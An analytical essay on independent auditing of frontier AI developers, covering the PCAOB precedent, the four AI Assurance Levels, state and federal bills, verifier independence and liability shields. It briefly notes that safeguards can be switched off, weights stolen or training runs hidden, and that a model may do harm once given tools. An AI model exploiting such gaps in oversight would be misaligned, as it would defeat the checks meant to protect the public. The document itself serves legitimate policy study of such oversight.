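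Some of the best evidence on inspections comes from countries that refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. A 2016 paper by Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies, some open to PCAOB inspection and some not. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The two groups of countries may differ in other ways, but the result fits an earlier study by Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox, which found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the reform and that they had tended to do worse work than the firms that stayed.

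Audits are still far from reliable. PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, and a poorly supported opinion may still be correct. The inspectors can also be compromised. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million fine after its staff used leaked lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of the leaks came from a PCAOB employee who hoped for a job at the firm.

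### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adapts this system to AI. Miles Brundage, who also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims, works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. The other contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get more work if audits became compulsory.

Some supporters of licensing want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give the wrong impression of the company's risks. The audit may not cover riskier models that staff use internally, and the company might loosen a filter a week later. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still do harm once it can use tools and work for hours on its own. A company might also guard its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed on internal servers, where a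 thief could copy them and run the model without safeguards.

Auditors would look at computing hardware and governance as well as models. For example, a gap in the records of computing power could be the only sign of an undeclared model.

The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are its own loose estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion | Cost |
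|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Most of what the company says | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new cyberattacks | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, computing records, interviews across the company | That the parts it sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving it | The company's test results can be reproduced, and it followed its release rules | $1 million or more |
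| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has found an unknown way around the checks | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

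An assurance level describes how sure the auditor is of its conclusions, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

They rated the best practice of late 2025 as AAL-1. Most evaluators then had only black-box access, and they usually studied one model at one moment under privately negotiated terms. METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report counts as one of the first AAL-1 audits. METR's later study of research speed at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, but it covered only one question.

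The main obstacle to the two highest levels is ensuring that auditors see everything relevant. An auditor can verify every document it receives and still miss one that the company held back. Someone can switch off a safeguard in seconds or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Rewards for whistleblowers would help, as would a full account of a company's computing power, but nobody can yet produce one reliably. Companies' need for secrecy is another obstacle. In January 2026 the authors thought that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

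### Findings that expire

An audit may no longer be accurate once the system changes. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to expire when any of them changes. Auditors would review areas that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year and after each major release or serious incident. Software would monitor areas that change quickly, such as filters.

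A rule that cancelled audit findings after every small update to a system would leave companies permanently unaudited. According to the paper, nobody has agreed how big a change should trigger a new review.

### Who pays the auditor, and who checks it

In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. This limit would be hard to apply to AI. An auditor that worked only for five leading developers and earned the same from each would get 20% of its fees from every client. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to get below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors could earn money from other kinds of work.

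The paper also recommends cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors, in either direction. Many of the best-qualified people have recently worked for a developer or own shares in one. The paper would bar anyone with direct shares in a company from leading its audit but let them contribute if they disclosed the shares. People who had left a developer too recently to lead an audit could still do narrow technical tasks.

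Insurers could pay for audits instead, or a regulator could pay from a pool funded by a levy. Cost is not a serious obstacle. One bill before Congress would apply its strictest rules to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. An audit costing $5 million a year would be at most 0.3% of such a company's average annual revenue. The paper does not choose a payment method but expresses hope for progress by the end of 2026.

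A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors could report much more accurately if the companies they audit didn't choose and pay them. Plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 on a trial with 473 plants. For about half of them, auditors were randomly assigned and got a fixed fee from a central pool, and a second team repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. It is also easier to measure smoke a second time than to repeat a judgement about a company's safety culture.

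Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee AI auditors. It would accredit auditors, have a second team repeat some audits with the same access, and revoke the credentials of those who did bad work. It would be a nonprofit, so it could pay more than the government does, but the government would approve its standards. To make capture harder, they want many of its board members to come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments to share the power to appoint them.

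### State bills

California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, was an early attempt to write private verifiers into law. The attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage that their models caused. The legislature did not pass the bill that year. Fathom, which campaigns for such verifiers and calls them independent verification organisations, reports in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April 2026 and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May.

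California, New York and Illinois have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most capable models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), introduced in May, would add a yearly check by an outside verifier on whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. The developer would choose and pay the verifier, but payment could not depend on the result, and neither could have a financial stake in the other. From 2029, verifiers would need accreditation from a state office.

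A company with vague rules can easily follow them. The New York bill partly addresses this by having the verifier report where the framework needs more detail. The verifier would also have to say whether its findings are inconsistent with the company's public statements about risk. That check could have applied to Anthropic's public statements about its research speed-up. The verifier would publish its own summary, so a company could not keep a bad result to itself the way New York City employers can.

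### The federal bills and the companies' proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would license verifiers. The verifiers would audit large developers every six months and receive a liability shield, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework so far but thought overriding the states made it harmful on balance.

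In July, the two representatives introduced a new version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It has two separate checks. A large developer would hire a third party each year to audit whether it follows its own framework. A very large developer, with at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years and $5 billion in revenue, would also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough. The verifier's work would cover models the company uses only internally. The verifier would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw the report.

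The July text sets a loose standard. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and each verifier proposes its own way of assessing this when it applies for a licence. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A verifier that puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1% expects a yearly loss of $10 billion and passes the model, while one that puts it at 10% expects a loss of $100 billion and fails it.

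The text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The regulator could raise this threshold but not lower it, and so could not extend the law to dangerous models trained with fewer calculations.

OpenAI and Anthropic published their own proposals around the time of the June draft. Fathom reports that under OpenAI's proposal, developers could hire their own auditors, CAISI would set only the audit method, and the government could advise on releases but not block them. Anthropic called for licensed evaluators, pooled funding, and government power to block or deter the release of models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. Fathom is unsurprisingly most critical of OpenAI's proposal, which departs furthest from Fathom's own model, but the differences are real.

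Anthropic's position looked weaker in October, when Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today.

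*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three federal proposals that existed by early December, none of which had become law. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside the companies. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

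| Proposal | Who does the checking | Who licenses or oversees them | Who sets the standard | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, 2025 | Private certifier | State attorney general | Certifier, in a plan the attorney general approves | No certificate, so no legal defence |
| New York S. 10373 | Verifier that the developer hires | State office, from 2029 | Developer's own framework | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
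| June federal draft | Licensed verifier | CAISI | CAISI | Attorneys general can go to court |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Auditor that the developer hires | CAISI sets the audit method | Not CAISI | Government can advise |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Licensed evaluator, with pooled funding | Government | CAISI | Government can block or deter release |
| FRONTIER, December | Private verifier | Commerce Department | No binding federal safety standard | Government can block the model |
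| MONITOR | Private verifier | Commerce Department | Federal regulator | No approval, so no release |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators | Commerce Department | Government | Commerce Secretary can block release |

The White House is moving faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its task force on superintelligence has told the leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The companies will therefore probably choose their auditors before any federal licensing system exists.

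### Competition to be lenient

Supporters of private verifiers expect competition to improve verification methods. But if developers choose their own verifiers, verifiers may also compete by being lenient. Suppose a company's safeguards are inadequate, and each of five licensed verifiers has an independent 20% chance of passing them anyway. If a regulator assigned a verifier at random, the company would have a 20% chance of passing. If the company could find out how all five would rule before hiring one, its chance of finding at least one that would pass it would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

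The July bill addresses this by requiring the regulator to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to lack acceptable safeguards. The verifier can keep its licence if it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make, so verifiers have a good reason to report faults in writing.

However, catastrophes are so rare that a lenient verifier might go many years without a client causing one. The regulator can act before a disaster only if someone discovers that the verifier's work was poor, so the threat is credible only with regular inspections like the PCAOB's. Random assignment would remove the incentive to be lenient more directly, and I think the Gujarat trial makes it the better starting point. Otherwise, the regulator could require developers to disclose every verifier they approached, much as EU notified bodies must tell one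 another about certificates they refuse.

### Liability shields

Under SB 813, someone injured by a certified model could have lost a lawsuit because a private certifier had made a mistake. Courts can also force a company to hand over documents that an auditor never saw, so shielding developers from liability could weaken this second check on them as well as reduce compensation. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers a broad shield in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for a narrow shield is strongest when customers deliberately misuse a model in ways that even the best safeguards could not have prevented.

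Auditors have a stronger case than developers for protection from liability. An auditor paid $1 million might face a $1 billion claim, so it might reasonably refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. A developer could also sue an auditor whose honest report lowered its share price. The paper therefore supports limited protection for auditors who follow good practice, provided that either the auditor or the developer remains liable for harm. A law could stop developers from suing over honest findings while still letting injured people sue over careless ones. The SAFE AI Act takes the opposite approach to SB 813 and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

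### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most capable models at the end of 2025. If audits became compulsory too quickly, auditors might do many of them badly. The July bill allows for this by giving very large developers up to a year to hire a verifier, counted from when the regulator has licensed one with room for new clients. But if no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin.

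The shortage of auditors is less serious if the law covers only the leading companies, since five teams of 20 would need just 100 people. More auditors could come from universities, whose researchers have many of the right skills and fewer ties to the companies. The paper proposes basic certificates for auditors, with extra ones in fields such as biosecurity, and would let uncertified specialists work under a lead auditor. It would be much harder to find enough people for the continuous work that AAL-3 requires.

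### Government inspectors instead

The government could also inspect AI companies itself. In comments on a blueprint that assumes private assessors, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five leading developers, a government-run assessment "could be faster and more independent" than building a new private industry. Like bank examiners, government inspectors would not depend on a company's goodwill for money or access.

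Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and retain enough experts and to keep up with new models, and that no single institution should have too much control over AI. The UK's AI Security Institute weakens the argument about hiring, since it has more than 100 technical staff. Governments would also need expertise to license private auditors, because officials who can't evaluate a model will find it hard to tell whether an auditor has evaluated it well.

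The argument about concentrated power is stronger. In 2026 US bank regulators narrowed what their examiners could formally object to, and a government that wanted faster AI development could do the same to its AI inspectors. Private verifiers licensed by the same government would be affected too, but they could still publish their findings if the law gave them that right. Speed is also a problem, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. In the meantime, the government could hire private specialists to work under its own inspectors, as the EU's AI Office may already do.
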